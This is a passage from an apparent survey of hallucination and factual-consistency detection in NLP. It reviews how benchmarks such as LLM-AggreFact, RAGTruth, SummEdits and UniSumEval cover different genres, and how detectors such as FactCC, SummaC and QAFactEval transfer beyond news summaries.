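*TRUE* covers four tasks (summarisation, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrasing) but only two genres of source document, news and Wikipedia. Its 11 datasets contain about 105,000 examples, each labelled consistent or inconsistent. All five summarisation sets use news articles. The other six sets use Wikipedia and contain 95% of the examples. In the dialogue sets, for instance, a chatbot's reply has to agree with a Wikipedia passage.

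Most of the claims in *TRUE* are also not errors made by a text generator. Its two fact-verification sets and its paraphrasing set make up 85% of the examples. Annotators wrote the claims in the fact-verification sets, and the paraphrasing set was made by swapping words and translating sentences into another language and back.

LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark introduced with *MiniCheck*, is more varied. It combines ten human-labeled datasets, and nearly all of its claims come from language models or search engines. The table classifies the datasets by source document and gives the size of each test set.

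| Dataset | Source documents | Claims | Test claims | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact (CNN/DM) | News articles | Summaries by fine-tuned models | 558 | 10% |
| AggreFact (XSum) | News articles | Summaries by fine-tuned models | 558 | 49% |
| TofuEval (MediaSum) | Interviews | Sentences from summaries on a set topic | 726 | 24% |
| TofuEval (MeetingBank) | City council meetings | Sentences from summaries on a set topic | 772 | 19% |
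| WiCE | Web pages cited in Wikipedia | Sentences from Wikipedia | 358 | 69% |
| REVEAL | Wikipedia paragraphs | Steps in a model's reasoning | 1,710 | 77% |
| ClaimVerify | Web pages cited by AI search engines | Sentences from their answers | 1,088 | 27% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Retrieved web documents | Single facts from chatbot answers | 1,566 | 76% |
| ExpertQA | Cited or retrieved documents | Sentences answering experts' questions | 3,702 | 20% |
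| LFQA | Web documents, some chosen at random | Sentences answering questions from Reddit | 1,911 | 41% |

News makes up 9% of the 12,949 test claims. Two thirds of the claims come with web documents of mixed genre, which could be news reports, academic papers or company pages. A detector's score on ExpertQA is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles any one genre. Two of the datasets, LFQA and ClaimVerify, use questions from the social-media site Reddit, but the detector checks the answers against web pages, so no Reddit post is used as a source document.

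The labelling rule is strict. Several of the original datasets had a "partially supported" label, which *MiniCheck* counts as unsupported.

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu et al., 2024) tests retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model receives documents along with a request and has to rely on them. It contains 17,790 responses from six models to 2,965 inputs. About a third are news summaries, and another third answer everyday questions using three web passages each. The rest describe restaurants and nightlife venues using structured data and up to three customer reviews from Yelp.

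Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field marked the hallucinated words in each response. They classified each marked passage as either conflicting with the source or baseless, and as either evident or subtle. They agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of marked passages, and a third review settled large differences.

Annotators found hallucinations in 69% of the business descriptions but in only about 30% of the summaries and answers. The rate for descriptions was higher partly because some of the source data was missing. If a restaurant's entry for outdoor seating was blank and the model wrote that the restaurant had none, the annotators marked a hallucination. They tagged these cases, and used a separate tag for statements that might be true but were missing from the source, so that other researchers can apply a looser definition of hallucination.

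### Scientific claims

Feng and colleagues used three scientific sets to test transfer from news:

- SciFact has 773 claims taken from citation sentences in biomedical papers, with the abstract of the cited paper as evidence.
- HealthVer has 4,447 claims drawn from a collection of questions about COVID-19, with research papers on the disease as evidence.
- CovidFact has 1,257 claims from r/COVID19, a Reddit forum, with scientific papers and Google search results as evidence.

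All three benchmarks concern biomedicine, and two are about a single disease. CovidFact takes its claims from Reddit but tests whether a detector can check them against research. It doesn't test whether a detector can check a summary of a Reddit thread, which would require reading the thread itself.

The sizes above exclude some claims that Feng and colleagues removed from SciFact and HealthVer. Both sets originally had three labels: supported, refuted and not enough information. The researchers dropped the third to match FactCollect's two labels, so neither set tests the detectors on anything like the out-of-article errors common in XSum summaries.

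### Benchmarks built to vary the genre

SummEdits and UniSumEval are the main benchmarks designed to compare genres. Both call them "domains".

To build SummEdits, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues collected 40 documents for most genres, with a summary of each, and an annotator discarded any summary that was badly written or inaccurate. GPT-3.5 then made many small edits to each remaining summary, some of which changed its meaning. For example, a summary of a paper on image generation says that a method helps "when training data is limited", and one edit changed "limited" to "abundant". The same annotator then labelled each edited version consistent, inconsistent or borderline, and the researchers removed the borderline cases.

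The resulting benchmark has 6,348 edited summaries in ten genres, 37% of them consistent with their source documents. Annotators who have already read a document can judge a small edit quickly, so each example cost about a twentieth as much as in earlier benchmarks. Agreement between annotators was also much higher, at 0.92.

However, the examples are less varied than their number suggests, because many share a source document. Only 58% of the original summaries remained after the first step, which leaves about 23 documents per genre. The 853 examples for US bills, for instance, come from at most 40 bills.

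*UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) contains errors that models made without being told to. Nine models summarised 200 texts from each of nine genres. An automatic evaluator identified the texts on which at least one model had hallucinated, and the benchmark keeps 25 of these per genre, which gives 225 summaries per genre and 2,025 in total. Because the benchmark keeps only texts that caused hallucinations, its error rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use.

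Three crowdworkers checked every sentence. To help them with long documents, the researchers highlighted the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence and showed them the automatic evaluator's verdict. This may have biased the labels towards the evaluator's judgements, although the researchers used test questions with known answers to catch workers who just copied the verdict.

Agreement varied widely between genres. It was 0.78 for how-to guides and everyday conversations, 0.63 for news, 0.49 for government reports, 0.48 for science fiction, 0.43 for interviews and 0.42 for medical papers. The four lowest genres all have long texts, but meetings also have long texts and reached 0.65, so length doesn't fully explain the low agreement. Less reliable labels lower the score that even a perfect detector can reach, so detectors appear to transfer worse to medical papers than they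 really do.

These two benchmarks come closer than the others to isolating the effect of genre. In each, a single team applied one labelling rule to all genres, and the same models produced the errors. But both benchmarks have few documents. Suppose a detector is right on 75% of UniSumEval's 225 summaries for one genre. If the summaries were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 points. If the detector was always right or always wrong on all nine summaries of the same text, the margin would be about 17 points. The true margin is between the two, so a difference of a few points between genres is weak evidence that the detector works better on one of them.

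Using one rule for every genre also has a drawback, because the criteria for a good summary differ between genres, according to *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025). The paper introduces a bilingual benchmark with genre-specific criteria.

### Newer benchmarks

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 cover more tasks but add few genres. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six existing datasets in which annotators marked the hallucinated words. Its 6,461 examples cover six tasks, including translation and writing biographies, but at least 45% of the examples are news summaries. Huang and Lane say that modern language models wrote the responses, but 38% come from summarisation and translation systems published between 2017 and 2020. Even within news, the datasets differ greatly in the share of words marked as hallucinated, which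 is 3% in RAGTruth's summaries and 47% in a set of BBC summaries by the older systems.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combines 17 datasets that range from school mathematics to computer code. GPT-4o-mini labelled the responses by comparing them with reference answers. XSum is the only summarisation dataset, so the benchmark is useful for studying changes of task but not of genre. The paper also compares its coverage with that of HalluMix, another mixed-task benchmark, which it lists as covering summaries, open-ended questions and answers based on supplied documents. It does not specify HalluMix's genres.

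*Halluverse-M^3* (2026) labels errors by whether they affect an entity, a relation or a whole sentence. It covers question answering and dialogue summarization in four languages.

### Coverage by genre

The next table sorts examples by the genre of the source document. An example is a summary or answer in some benchmarks and a single claim in others, so the figures are only roughly comparable. "Science sets" means SciFact, HealthVer and CovidFact. The LLM-AggreFact figures are for its test set.

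| Source genre | FactCollect | FRANK | AggreFact | TRUE | LLM-AggreFact | RAGTruth | Science sets | SummEdits | UniSumEval | SHAM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 9,567 | 2,250 | 9,319 | 5,245 | 1,116 | 5,658 | – | 819 | 225 | 2,895 |
| Wikipedia | – | – | – | 99,876 | 1,710 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Mixed web documents | – | – | – | – | 8,625 | 5,934 | – | – | – | 1,442 |
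| Business data and reviews | – | – | – | – | – | 6,198 | – | – | – | 900 |
| Interviews and podcasts | – | – | – | – | 726 | – | – | 500 | 225 | – |
| Meetings | – | – | – | – | 772 | – | – | 431 | 225 | – |
| Chats and everyday dialogue | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 664 | 450 | – |
| Sales calls and emails | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 1,133 | – | – |
| How-to guides | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 225 | – |
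| Government reports | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 225 | – |
| Legal bills | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 853 | – | – |
| Biomedical papers | – | – | – | – | – | – | 6,477 | – | 225 | – |
| Other research papers | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 466 | – | – |
| Earnings calls | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 668 | – | – |
| Fiction and plays | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 814 | 225 | – |
| Whole books | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
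| Clinical notes | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Social-media threads | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Other or unspecified | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 1,224 |

News appears in nine of the ten columns, but those columns overlap heavily. Summaries of the same 500 BBC articles, for example, appear in FactCollect, AggreFact, *TRUE* and SHAM-Bench. Good results on all four are much weaker evidence than good results on four separate collections.

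Six genres appear in only one benchmark. Four of them (sales conversations, bills, earnings calls and research papers outside biomedicine) appear only in SummEdits, so every unsupported example in those genres is an artificial edit. Three genres have no examples.

### The thinly covered genres

**Social-media threads.** In 2023 Feng and colleagues wrote that neither they nor others had explored social media enough. None of the later benchmarks in the table covers it. The nearest material is the Yelp reviews in RAGTruth, which ordinary users wrote, but these accompany structured data about a business and are not replies to one another. SummEdits has 664 edited summaries of messenger-style chats. The chats share some of the informality of social media but lack usernames, platform slang and large numbers of participants.

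GUMSum is a small exception. It contains expert-written summaries of 213 documents in 12 genres, including Reddit discussions. *Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains* uses 95 labelled examples from it, about eight per genre, which is too few to estimate a detector's accuracy on any one genre.

**Legal texts.** The largest set in the table is SummEdits' 853 edited summaries of US bills. The same two professional annotators and three of the researchers labelled all ten SummEdits genres, so the bills did not have their own legal specialists. Contracts and court judgments have no row because none of these benchmarks has a separate set of them. For ExpertQA, specialists in 32 fields, including law, wrote 2,177 questions and judged AI systems' answers. LLM-AggreFact uses 7,475 sentences from those answers, an average of about 230 per field, but reports a single score for all fields.

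**Clinical notes.** Medical hallucination benchmarks consist mostly of questions and answers. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) found 15 articles on detecting or reducing hallucinations. They drew mainly on medical exams and public question sets, and few datasets dealt directly with detection. *MedHallu* (2025) has 10,000 samples, but a program generated them with little human involvement. *MedHal* (2025) is closer to hospital work because it includes summarisation and information extraction as well as questions. The paper lists its reliance on generated content as its main limitation.

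**Financial reports.** SummEdits has 668 edited summaries of earnings calls, in which company executives present results to investors. Agreement on these was 0.96, among the highest of the ten genres. HaluBench, which *HalluClean* (2025) uses to test a detector, includes questions from FinanceBench, a financial question-answering set. Neither benchmark tests summaries of written annual reports, which might require a detector to compare a sentence with a table of figures.

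**Fiction and books.** SummEdits has 814 edited summaries of scenes from Shakespeare, each about 700 words long. UniSumEval has 225 summaries of science-fiction stories, with natural errors and crowdworkers' labels. None of the benchmarks in the table contains a whole novel, which is a much harder source because the evidence for one sentence in a summary can be spread over hundreds of pages.

**Meetings.** Meetings are the best covered of the genres with few benchmarks. TofuEval has 2,379 sentences from summaries of city council meetings, with natural errors and labels from professional linguists. Even so, agreement between the linguists was only 0.40. Agreement between Lee and colleagues' crowdworkers reached 0.65 on meetings with the help of highlighting and automatic verdicts, although some of it may come from seeing the same verdicts. Council meetings are formal and public, so results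 on them may not hold for a company's internal meetings.

**Science outside biomedicine.** SummEdits includes 466 edited one-sentence summaries of computer science abstracts. ExpertQA covers 32 fields and has naturally occurring errors labeled by experts, but its source documents include web pages and other search results as well as papers. None of these benchmarks has a separate set for physics, chemistry or the social sciences.

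### Why the gaps persist

Labels cost even more in specialised genres. Niu and colleagues paid annotators $25 an hour to check everyday questions, restaurant descriptions and news. A cardiologist or a tax lawyer would charge far more and take longer on each document. Crowdworkers are cheaper, but they agreed with each other least on UniSumEval's medical papers.

Natural errors are also becoming rarer, so annotators have to read many correct texts to find one mistake. In RAGTruth, GPT-4 hallucinated in 48 of its 989 answers to everyday questions. At that rate, annotators would have to check more than 10,000 answers to collect 500 hallucinated ones. Lee and colleagues got around this by selecting texts likely to cause errors, but that requires a detector that already works reasonably well in the genre. Errors the detector misses are less likely to enter the benchmark.

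Privacy is much of the reason benchmarks include so few clinical notes and company meetings. Hospitals cannot simply publish patients' records, whereas exam questions and research abstracts are already public. Removing names does not fully solve the problem, because it changes the text the model has to summarise. Lee and colleagues found that all nine of their summarisers hallucinated more when personal information was redacted. A benchmark of redacted notes could therefore contain different errors from those doctors would see in practice.

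Social media posts are public, but users delete them, moderators remove them and platforms restrict copying. A faithfulness benchmark needs the complete source, because a label can become wrong if a missing reply contained the supporting evidence.

### Synthetic errors

Artificial errors avoid most of these problems, because a researcher needs only correct texts from the genre and a language model to corrupt them. *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024) sampled 1,000 correct examples from each of three conversational datasets and chose three kinds of error by hand: nonsensical replies, inconsistent entities and irrelevant content. A language model then generated three candidates of each kind for every example. *SummExecEdit* (2024) uses a related method to produce harder edits to summaries.

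Deliberately generated hallucinations are less realistic because the errors reflect the instructions given to the model. In *MedHallu*, 76% of the hallucinated answers misinterpret the question and only 0.5% fabricate evidence. Those shares result from the generation method and don't measure how often medical chatbots make each mistake. Niu and colleagues warn that artificial hallucinations can differ substantially from natural ones, and *MiniCheck* leaves SummEdits and HaluEval out of LLM-AggreFact because their errors are unnatural.

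*MiniCheck* also provides some evidence that the difference matters. In its experiments, a detector trained on errors made with the SummEdits editing method did worse than chance on claims that require combining facts from several sentences. The test documents were also synthetic, so this result shows poor transfer between two kinds of artificial error. The loss on natural errors could be larger or smaller.

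For five genres, including podcasts, earnings calls and Shakespeare, SummEdits started from summaries written by ChatGPT. Annotators found that 17.8% of these, about 36, were inaccurate, and SummEdits discarded them because its method required accurate summaries to edit. Keeping them could have added natural errors in genres where benchmarks have very few.

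## Detectors built on news summaries

In 2019 there was no labelled training set for checking summaries against their sources, and paying people to create a large one was too expensive. Researchers worked around this with three detectors. FactCC is trained on artificial errors, SummaC reuses a model that compares sentences, and QAFactEval reuses models that generate and answer questions. Their developers tested all three only on news.

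### FactCC: artificial errors

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, started from sentences in CNN/DM articles. A program picked sentences at random and labelled them correct, since an article supports its own sentences. It made further correct examples by translating sentences into another language and back, which changes the wording but usually keeps the meaning. Then it corrupted the sentences using four rules:

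| Rule | Original | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Snow was predicted | Snow wasn't predicted |
| Entity swap | Charlton coach Guy Luzon | Charlton coach Bordeaux |
| Number swap | the $12.6 million lien | the $3.45 million lien |
| Pronoun swap | his estranged wife | your estranged wife |

Replacement names and numbers came from the same article, so a detector could not find the corrupted sentences just by looking for names and numbers missing from the article. The method produced about a million examples, half of them corrupted. The researchers used them to train BERT, an early pretrained language model, to label a single sentence as consistent or inconsistent with an article.

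Several of these choices suit news better than other genres. The researchers chose the rules after studying the errors of existing summarisers, which mostly confused names, numbers and pronouns. The name-finding program looks for people, places and institutions, so it would probably miss many gene names and references to sections of a law. Every training claim also restates a single sentence, because summarisers of the time mostly paraphrased single sentences or short passages. A summary of a research paper may condense several pages into one line, but FactCC's training data contain no such examples. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) lists heavily reworded summaries as FactCC's main weakness, and *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) says that rules can hardly simulate every type of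 error.

On 503 sentences from real news summaries, FactCC had a balanced accuracy of 74%. The same model scored 52% when trained on either FEVER's Wikipedia claims or MNLI, a general set of entailment pairs. Kryściński and colleagues suggest that this is because those texts differ from news and because summarisation models make errors that people writing claims do not, but the experiment can't show how much each difference matters.

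FactCC also transferred poorly within news. In tests by Laban and colleagues, it scored 76% on its developers' own test set but 59% on FRANK and 58% on a set of XSum summaries.

### SummaC: comparing sentences

Splitting the article and the summary into sentences raised one entailment model's balanced accuracy at checking summaries from 56% to 70%. Entailment models had at first seemed useless for this task. Laban and colleagues argued that the inputs were too long, because the models had learned from pairs of sentences and then received whole articles.

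The simpler version of SummaC, SummaC-ZS, averages the highest score for each summary sentence, so one wrong score can hide an error. SummaC-Conv uses all the scores instead. Suppose a summary sentence gets support scores of 0.02, 0.98, 0.43 and 0.00 from four source sentences. Sorting these into five equal bins gives counts of 2, 0, 1, 0 and 1, which a small trained layer converts into one score for the sentence. SummaC-Conv actually uses 50 bins, and its developers trained the layer on 10,000 of FactCC's artificial news examples. It averaged 74.4% on six news test sets, compared with 72.1% for SummaC-ZS.

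Both versions may perform worse when the source is much longer than a news article. The articles in FactCC's test set average 33 sentences. If each irrelevant source sentence had a 1% chance of wrongly getting a high entailment score, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such score would be 26% for a 30-sentence article and 92% for a 250-sentence paper. SummaC-ZS would then accept many unsupported claims. SummaC-Conv depends less on single scores, but a long paper produces far higher bin counts than any in the model's training data.

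The genre of the entailment model's training data also matters. SummaC-Conv scored 62% with a large model trained on SNLI, whose sentences are image captions, and 73% with one trained on MNLI. Laban and colleagues had expected the model trained on captions to do worst because captions are so unlike news. They left legal and scholarly texts to future work.

### QAFactEval: asking questions

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, proposed that answering the same questions from a summary and from its source should produce similar answers. They tested this on CNN/DM and XSum. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, then tried different components for each step of this approach and combined the best ones.

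Suppose that an article reports that the Knicks beat the Rockets, and the summary says that the Knicks beat the Bucks. QAFactEval works as follows:

1. It extracts noun phrases from the summary, such as "the Bucks".
2. A language model writes a question with that answer: "Who did the Knicks beat?"
3. A question-answering model tries to answer the question from the summary. If it can't, the question is probably badly formed, and the program drops it.
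4. The same model answers the question from the article: "the Rockets". If it finds no answer there, the question scores 0.
5. Another model scores how well the two answers match, which here gives a low score. The summary's score is the average over all its questions.

An error at any step can cause a false alarm. In one of the paper's examples, an article reports that the band Twisted Sister will play two shows, and the summary correctly says that "the band" will. The question-answering model found no answer in the article to "Who will perform two shows?", so the statement scored 0.

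Using named entities instead of noun phrases as the answers in the first step cut balanced accuracy on validation data from 77.5% to 66.4%, because a summary contained only about three named entities but more than ten noun phrases. The loss could be larger for a bill or a paper's methods section, where much of the content concerns conditions and procedures. Noun phrases avoid part of this problem, but a question about one might still miss a change from "may" to "must".

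QAFactEval depends on news mainly through its design choices. Its question-generation model was trained on a dataset based on Wikipedia, but Fabbri and colleagues used news summaries to choose every component and to set a separate threshold for each dataset. QAFactEval averaged 77.8% on the six news datasets, higher than SummaC-Conv.

Developers continued to test on news even when they intended their detectors for other domains too. *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023) introduces a metric that compares who did what to whom in a summary and its source. The paper presents the metric's adjustable weights as an easy way to adapt it to other domains, but all the test summaries come from CNN/DM and XSum.

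### Expert judgements on news, bills and medical papers

Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues (2024) tested these detectors across genres in *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains*. They took 50 articles each from news (CNN/DM and XSum), US bills and biomedical papers (PubMed). Two language models, GPT-3.5 and the smaller Flan-T5-XL, summarised every article using the same short prompt, giving 100 summaries per genre.

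The researchers hired two experts for each genre: linguists for news, attorneys for bills and physicians for medical papers. The experts marked each summary sentence that the source did not support, so the labels measure faithfulness. The table gives the rank correlation between each detector's scores and the experts' judgements. The last row does the same for a much simpler measure, the share of a summary's three-word sequences that also appear in the source.

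| | News | US bills | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences per source | 26 | 78 | 80 |
| Summary sentences with an error | 13% | 11% | 4% |
| Experts' agreement on which summaries had errors, corrected for chance | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| **Rank correlation with experts** | | | |
| QAFactEval | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| QuestEval | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
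| Three-word overlap | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.16 |

All four detectors did much worse outside news. QuestEval (2021) had the lowest correlation in every genre, possibly because it scores relevance as well as consistency. It also generates questions from the source, so a faithful summary can lose points for leaving things out.

The news summaries contained the most errors, which surprised Ramprasad and colleagues. Many of these errors were invented details. For example, one summary gave an author the first name Jeffrey, although the article used only his surname, Silberman. Errors in summaries of bills and medical papers more often misrepresented something in the source. The researchers suspect that the models had seen more news in training and filled in details from memory. When given only the titles of articles, the models reproduced more of the news articles than of the others, which supports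 this explanation.

Other explanations are possible. The summaries of medical papers copied the most text, which makes errors less likely. The papers were also unusually short, because the researchers excluded any article too long for the models, and only about 200 PubMed papers qualified. Different professions judged different genres, so the linguists may have been stricter than the physicians.

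### How much of the drop is real

Ramprasad and colleagues warn that the low correlations on PubMed could be due to the scarcity of errors. The 100 medical summaries averaged 0.16 erroneous sentences each, or about 16 in total. Most summaries were therefore tied at zero errors, and a detector cannot raise its correlation by how it ranks tied summaries.

A rough calculation can test this explanation. If a share $p$ of summaries contain an error and the experts' chance-corrected agreement is $\kappa$, the highest rank correlation to expect from a perfect detector is about

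$$\rho_{\max} \approx \sqrt{3p(1-p)}\;\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{1+\kappa}}$$

The first factor allows for ties and the second for unreliable labels. The calculation assumes that each faulty summary contains one error and that $\kappa$ measures how reliable one expert is.

| | News | US bills | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from a perfect detector | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Expected from QAFactEval if it worked as well as on news | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
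| QAFactEval's actual correlation | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

With 100 summaries, the 95% margin of error on a low correlation is about 0.2. The PubMed result is within that margin of what QAFactEval would score if its performance had not dropped, so it is very weak evidence that the detector fails on medical papers. The result on bills is slightly outside the margin, which is some evidence of a real drop, but it comes from only 50 documents and two attorneys.

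The study also doesn't isolate the effect of genre, because the bills and papers were about three times as long as the news articles and the mix of errors was different. However, poorly chosen thresholds can't explain the drop, since rank correlation doesn't use a threshold.

### Dialogue

Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, compared news with SAMSum, a set of everyday conversations written by linguists. They tested FEQA, which, like QAFactEval, generates questions from the summary and answers them from the source. They did not test FactCC, SummaC or QAFactEval itself.

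When the researchers inserted up to three errors into correct summaries, FEQA mainly detected wrong entities in both genres. Three wrong entities lowered its average score from 55 to 30 on dialogue and from 28 to 16 on XSum. Three errors of other kinds, such as negations, lowered it only to 52 and 26.

The researchers then tested the metrics on real errors in 250 machine-written summaries from each of XSum and SAMSum. A useful metric's score should fall as the number of errors rises, giving a clearly negative correlation. FEQA's correlation was 0.04 on XSum and −0.03 on SAMSum, and none of the ten metrics did better than −0.17 on either dataset. These results show that metrics that do well on artificial errors may not do well on real ones, even within a genre. They are not evidence that the metrics transfer badly to dialogue, because the metrics barely worked on news.

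The results also make it less clear whether a metric should generate its questions from the source or from the summary. Gabriel and colleagues found that a metric that generates questions from the source was the more robust across genres. Fabbri and colleagues generate questions only from the summary, because they think using questions from the source conflates consistency with relevance.

### Long documents

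Document length varies widely between genres. An average CNN/DM article has about 800 tokens (words or parts of words) and an XSum article about 400, compared with 1,700 for a US bill, 3,100 for a PubMed paper, 6,400 for a paper from the preprint server arXiv and 9,400 for a report by the US Government Accountability Office. FactCC is built on BERT, which accepts at most 512 tokens. Text past the limit is usually cut off, so a detector may reject a true statement because the evidence for it was in the missing part.

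In *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*, Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022) adapted several detectors to long documents and tested them on arXiv papers and GovReport, a collection of government reports. Three annotators checked 204 summaries from each dataset. SummaC needed no retraining. For FactCC, the researchers raised the input limit to about 8,000 tokens and repeated the full training procedure on each genre. They gave the question-answering metrics, FEQA and QUAL, a short extract of the source instead of the full text.

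| Detector | Rank correlation, arXiv | Rank correlation, GovReport |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| FactCC, retrained on the same genre | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| QUAL | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| FEQA | 0.05 | 0.00 |

A lack of errors can't explain these low scores, because 35% of the arXiv summaries and 81% of the GovReport summaries contained at least one. SummaC still worked to some extent. Its results here are closer to those Ramprasad and colleagues reported for bills than to those they reported for PubMed, though the comparison is rough because the summarisers and annotators were different.

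FactCC did worse than SummaC even though only FactCC had trained on documents from the right genre, which suggests that unfamiliar vocabulary was not its main problem. Either its corruption rules do not produce errors like the real ones, or the longer input made the task too hard. The question-answering metrics may have failed partly because the extracts left out the evidence. Their language models also mattered, since replacing FEQA's question-answering model with one pretrained on scientific text raised its Pearson correlation on arXiv from 0.06 to 0.22.

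The study's clearest evidence on genre comes from BARTScore. This metric measures how likely the summariser BART would be to write the given summary of the given source, on the assumption that unlikely wording often signals an error. Koh and colleagues trained BART further on documents and reference summaries from different collections, then scored the same test summaries each time. No factuality labels were necessary. These are the rank correlations with the annotators:

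| BART's additional training | Tested on arXiv | Tested on GovReport |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| arXiv papers | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| PubMed papers | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Government reports | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Training on the same genre gave the best results for both government reports and arXiv papers, although training on PubMed did equally well for arXiv. Training on arXiv papers hardly helped with government reports, and training on government reports did not help with arXiv papers. Dataset size doesn't explain this, since GovReport has about 20,000 documents and the arXiv collection has more than 200,000.

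But the test summaries also came from BART and a similar model, PEGASUS, both trained on the same two collections. Training BARTScore on GovReport therefore adapted it to the genre and also made it more like the models whose summaries it was scoring, and that similarity may account for some of the gain.

Different detectors also missed different errors. SummaC was good at catching wrong entities and information absent from the source but poor at catching incorrect links between a summary's sentences, because it checks each sentence separately. BARTScore had the opposite pattern. Averaging their scores raised the best Pearson correlation from 0.32 to 0.38 on arXiv and from 0.51 to 0.59 on GovReport.

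Another solution is to select the relevant parts of a long source before checking the summary against them. Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *LongDocFACTScore*, estimate that existing metrics cut off more than half of a long document on average. Their method finds the three source sentences most similar to each summary sentence, adds the sentences before and after each, and scores the summary sentence against each resulting passage. It then averages the best scores across all summary sentences. In their experiments on long documents, this method agreed more closely with human judgements than any other metric they tried.

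Their new test set makes that result look better than it should. It contains three summaries of each of 15 PubMed and 15 arXiv papers. Experts judged each summary sentence against two passages instead of reading the whole paper. A program had selected those passages using the same kind of similarity search as the detector. If the search missed the real evidence, the experts and the detector would both tend to mark a true sentence as unsupported, and that shared mistake would count as agreement. The shortcut did make the labels more consistent. Chance-corrected agreement between clinicians on individual sentences was 0.76, compared with 0.11 between the physicians who read whole papers for Ramprasad and colleagues.

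### Reliance on word overlap

Three-word overlap, a count of copied phrases, had a higher rank correlation with the experts' judgments than any of the four detectors in all three genres of that study, even though the detectors are far more complex. The differences are small, and on news they could easily be due to chance.

Word overlap is a useful clue when most errors are invented details, because these bring in new words. It is much less useful when a summary misrepresents its source. For example, "the agency may revoke a licence" and "the agency must revoke a licence" share almost every word. If the detectors rely on overlap, they should do worse on bills, where misrepresentation was more common.

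Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested this reliance directly. They trained a small classifier on surface features only, such as the overlap of word pairs, the share of the summary's entities that appear in the source, and the ratio of the two texts' lengths. They then labelled each test example easy if the classifier was right with high confidence, hard if it was wrong and its confidence was not low, and medium otherwise.

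Every detector had its highest AUROC on the easy examples. SummaC-Conv and QuestEval scored much lower on the others. MiniCheck and a prompted language model, GPT-4o-mini, declined less on the medium examples but also did poorly on the hard ones. The study did not include FactCC or QAFactEval.

The surface classifier learned almost entirely from news summaries, while the test data came mostly from web documents, dialogue, meetings, Reddit and clinical conversations. A hard example is therefore one where clues that work on news lead to the wrong answer. The researchers pooled the genres, so it isn't known whether some contain more hard examples than others. Selecting hard examples this way will also lower the score of any detector that relies even partly on the same clues.

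In a further experiment, Ramprasad and Wallace avoided that problem by editing the summaries. They compared summaries with known errors to versions that a person had minimally corrected. They also had a language model paraphrase, simplify or reorder the summaries without changing their meaning. A good detector's score should rise after a correction and stay about the same after a harmless edit. SummaC-Conv's score did not rise after corrections but changed after harmless edits. MiniCheck's score often fell when an edit restated a fact using a negative.

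Even sentences that add no information can raise a score. In one example the researchers chose, SummaC-Conv gave 0.26 to a summary about 147 people in critical condition. Adding a sentence saying that the summary follows from the document raised the score to 0.85. On average, adding such phrases raised the scores of SummaC-Conv, MiniCheck and two other trained detectors by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as real corrections did for the detectors that responded to them.

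GPT-4o-mini was much harder to mislead in this way, but it sometimes relied on information from its training instead of the source. The researchers tested this with ConflictBank, a dataset that includes Wikipedia articles altered to state false facts. On the altered articles, GPT-4o-mini scored an unsupported but true summary above a supported but false one in about 3% of cases. On unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases.

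## Adding knowledge of entities and relations

A summary can copy every name correctly from its source and still misstate who did what to whom. Feng and colleagues thought that detectors miss such errors, especially in unfamiliar genres, because their underlying language models represent entities and relations poorly. Their detector, FactKB, starts from RoBERTa-base, a general-purpose language model released in 2019. They first trained it to fill in blanks in facts from a knowledge base, then to judge news summaries.

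A knowledge base stores facts as triples of an entity, a relation and another entity, such as (University of Edinburgh, located in, Scotland). The triples form a graph, with entities as points and relations as links. FactKB's facts come from YAGO, an encyclopedic knowledge base that draws on Wikidata.

### Three fill-in-the-blank tasks

RoBERTa originally learned language by predicting hidden words from the words around them, and the extra training works the same way. If $M$ is the set of hidden words in a text $d$, training adjusts the model to minimise

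$$-\sum_{w \in M} \log p(w \mid d \text{ without } M)$$

The three tasks differ in how they turn the knowledge base into text. In the formulas below, $e_i$ is an entity, $r_k$ is a relation, and $\epsilon$ and $\varphi$ give their names in words. The expression $a_{ij}=k$ means that relation $r_k$ links $e_i$ to $e_j$.

The task called "entity wiki" gathers the facts about one entity. If $\mathcal{E}_{e_i}$ is the set of entities linked directly to $e_i$, the text is

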